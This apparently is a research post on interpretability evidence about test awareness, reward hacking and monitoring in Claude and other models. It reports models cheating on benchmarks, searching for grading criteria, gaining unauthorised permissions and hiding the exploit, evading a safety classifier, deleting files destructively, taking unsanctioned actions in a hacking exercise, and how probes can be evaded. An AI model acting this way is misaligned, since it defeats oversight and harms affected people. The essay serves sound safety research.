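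Subtracting any of the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately raised its average score for misbehaviour. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Compliance with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic cautions that it ran these experiments on an early version of the model, using scenarios slightly different from those in the main audit.

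The controls make it unlikely that subtracting any vector of this size would have had the same effect, but they don't show that the loss of test awareness caused the increase. A harmful request in an audit can make a model suspect that the user is malicious or that the scenario is staged. A vector for test awareness could include both suspicions, which would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most. Subtracting a vector for distrust of the user would test this better than subtracting one built from sentences about trains.

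The push also acts on every turn, whether or not the model has recognised a test. In its main audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. If the early version was similar, most of the pushed turns had little awareness to suppress. If awareness had been restraining the model, the extra misbehaviour should be concentrated in the transcripts where awareness was detectable before the push. Reporting results separately for those transcripts would test this.

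Even the 7.6% figure depends on the detector, an activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer found test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from coding sessions inside Anthropic, so it distinguishes audits from ordinary work. But audits also involve higher stakes than most coding, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signals may be more common in high-stakes real use. A mean-difference probe for test awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

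### What the newest cards measure

Anthropic's later models seem to recognise tests more often. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and uses a different scoring method.

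The 43% is also a different kind of claim because it includes a causal judgement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a language-model judge rates it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share rated 6 or higher, which requires internal evidence connecting test awareness to a concrete choice. A plausible connection does not show that the model would have chosen differently without that awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the same card for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

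One can also measure the effect by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which was released alongside Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. It reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

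The experiment was quick and covered one environment, and the line may have discouraged cheating partly by implying that someone cared about the model's conduct. It is still more direct evidence of an effect on behaviour than the 43%. But it shows what happens when the model is told it is being tested. Developers also need to know how often the model infers this without being told, and its activations can help them find out.

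### How training changes a feature's effect

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Anthropic tried to trace changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour over this stage to particular features, and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed too. It also had difficulty finding a clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and the change in the feature's activity.

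To see why this is a problem, write $a$ for how active a feature is and $c$ for how much one unit of it raises the tendency to misbehave. Over a small range, its contribution is roughly

$$a \cdot c.$$

Suppose $a = 2$ and $c = 0.5$ at an early checkpoint, and $a = 3$ and $c = 0.1$ in the final model. The feature has become more active, but its contribution has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3. A researcher who tracked only its activity would think it had become more dangerous.

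A probe fitted at an earlier checkpoint can go out of date in two ways. The direction that carries the property may move, which lowers the probe's accuracy. Or the direction may stay in place while later layers start responding to it differently, in which case the probe scores as well as before but earlier steering and removal results no longer apply. Anthropic's finding is of the second kind. The earlier study of weakened refusals is an example of the first, since refitting the probe recovered part of the lost separation.

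After further training, developers who use a probe for monitoring need to recheck its error rates. Those who rely on a causal claim need to repeat the intervention, because a stable AUROC doesn't show that the effect remains.

A feature's effect can also vary within one version of a model. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched for them in the memory of another process. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced this behaviour, but because the model no longer considered the search and continued by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour and only greater strengthening caused refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and its badness. If so, a monitor reading this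 feature could raise an alarm both when the model is about to do something dangerous and when it is about to refuse.

Anthropic has stronger evidence about what precedes destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering an earlier version of the model towards emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration, or towards traits such as caution, had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless turns in similar transcripts. Together, these results support the claim that these representations affect destructive behaviour, at least in the version tested.

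### Monitors for cheating

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored activations during training, on a larger scale than before. An automated pipeline first identified SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The researchers then sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set.

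Such a threshold produces many false alarms when a pipeline uses many features. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Anthropic therefore had a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

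In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a guilt feature was active when it did. That solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it internally represented as wrong could encourage other misbehaviour. The flag was useful because it led someone to read the transcript, whether or not the guilt feature caused anything.

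Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the same idea to models from other developers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It computed a mean difference from simple synthetic code examples and built probes to detect the resulting signal. According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that language-model monitors miss when reading the models' written reasoning, and they generalise well beyond their training data. They also use little enough compute to run continuously, whereas having a second language model read every output would be slow and expensive.

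Goodfire supported its interpretation of the direction by finding the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only on speed tests, and another describes a machine-learning system that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These examples are evidence that the direction is related to cheating in general and not just to the code it came from, but they don't show that it makes a model cheat. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the direction and see whether the model cheats less, using pushes along related directions as controls.

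The examples also suggest that probes could raise false alarms, because both texts only discuss cheating. Anthropic had to filter out activations of this kind. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so a probe for reward hacking could succeed partly by detecting test awareness. It might therefore miss a model that cheats on ordinary work without suspecting a test.

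### When prediction is enough

Goodfire wants to use its probes to pause runs and to find faulty training environments. These uses may not require knowing what the signal does inside the model. On the pragmatic view that Joshi and colleagues criticise, they don't, because a monitor's error rate is the same whether or not later layers also use the signal.

For monitoring, a by-product of cheating may even be a better signal than a cause. Suppose a model can come to cheat in two ways, and both leave the same trace in its activations once it has settled on cheating. A probe that reads this trace detects both kinds of cheating, while a probe that reads a cause specific to one of them misses the other.

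Joshi and colleagues object that success on one test may not carry over to other settings. How serious this is for a monitor depends on why the signal and the behaviour occur together. If the model's decision to cheat produces the signal, the signal should also appear on new inputs. But if a shared cause such as benchmark formatting produces both the signal and the cheating, the probe may give no warning when the model cheats on a company's own code. Further training can break either connection, and it won't necessarily preserve a direction that no later layer uses.

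Probes are less reliable against deliberate evasion. Bailey and others found in 2025 that altering a model's activations can hide harmful behaviour from probes without changing the harmful output. Training a model to avoid triggering a monitor could have a similar result, by rewarding cheating that the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that its monitor found, but never used the features' activity directly as a training signal.

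Regularly checking a probe's error rate helps only when its mistakes can be found soon. For example, a developer can check a sample of runs for copied solutions every week and refit the probe when its error rate rises. This is much harder for rare or well-hidden behaviour, such as deceiving users only in unusual circumstances, because there may be no new labelled examples to show that the probe has failed. Causal evidence is more valuable in these cases, even if the probe is used only for monitoring.

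Uses other than monitoring need different evidence:

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Will the signal keep accompanying the behaviour? | Error rates on realistic and unfamiliar data, rechecked after further training |
| Auditing | Does good behaviour depend on something absent from real use? | Readings to find suspicious cases, then a change to the prompt or activations |
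| Editing | Does a change here alter the behaviour without other damage? | An intervention on the version to be released, with controls and tests of side effects |
| Explaining an incident | Would this model have acted differently without the suspected cause? | Repeated reruns of the same case with only that cause changed |

### Explaining what a model did

The last row is the most demanding, and developers face it whenever a model does something alarming. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to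 Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested.

A probe could detect test awareness in the newer models without showing that it restrained them. Suppressing that awareness and rerunning the exercise would be a better test. But suppression also made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse. If it does the same in the newer models, they might attack more often for that reason, even if test awareness hadn't been restraining them.

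In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well activation-reading tools support causal explanations. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error that the agent traced to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and rerunning the model shows whether it does.

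A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to predict these measured outcomes by reading a transcript and estimating the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five queries to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This result held across two target models, three families of predicting models and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

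The tools sometimes produced relevant information. For the coding error, one tool described the model as generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent identify the misleading names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which offset these gains. The outputs usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

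Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simpler than those in system cards, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed. These can be valuable in themselves, but they often imply a causal claim. For example, saying that a model saw its workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have used one it saw as illegitimate. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

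This seems right, although the study doesn't show that the tools are useless for finding causes. Its agents were given a specific hypothesis and only had to judge it. In a real investigation, thinking of the right hypothesis may be the hardest part, and natural language autoencoders have a better record at that.

A natural language autoencoder combines a verbalizer of the kind used on Mythos Preview with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the verbalizer's description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original $h$. They measured success by

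$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be true, and they sometimes include invented details.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers followed this lead and corroborated it by inspecting the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

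The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. This redirected the rhyme about half the time. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they checked that the tool detected test awareness more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. These checks support using the tool as a detector, but they don't measure how much test awareness changes behaviour.

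Karvonen and colleagues also recommend separating what a transcript already reveals from what only the tools add. The Mythos Preview card has an example of each. In one, the model gained unauthorised permissions through a configuration file and made the exploit disable itself afterwards. Features for concealment were active, but the model had called the method "sneaky", so a careful reader would have been suspicious anyway. In the other, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting, and the model wrote a comment telling the user to add it later. The comment didn't mention concealment or evasion, but features for both were active, so the activations added information. The verbalizer, however, described the model as regarding its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers the two readings compatible, since a model can represent that it is bypassing a check without representing the bypass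 as wrong. Neither reading shows whether the model would have stopped if it had regarded the workaround as wrong.
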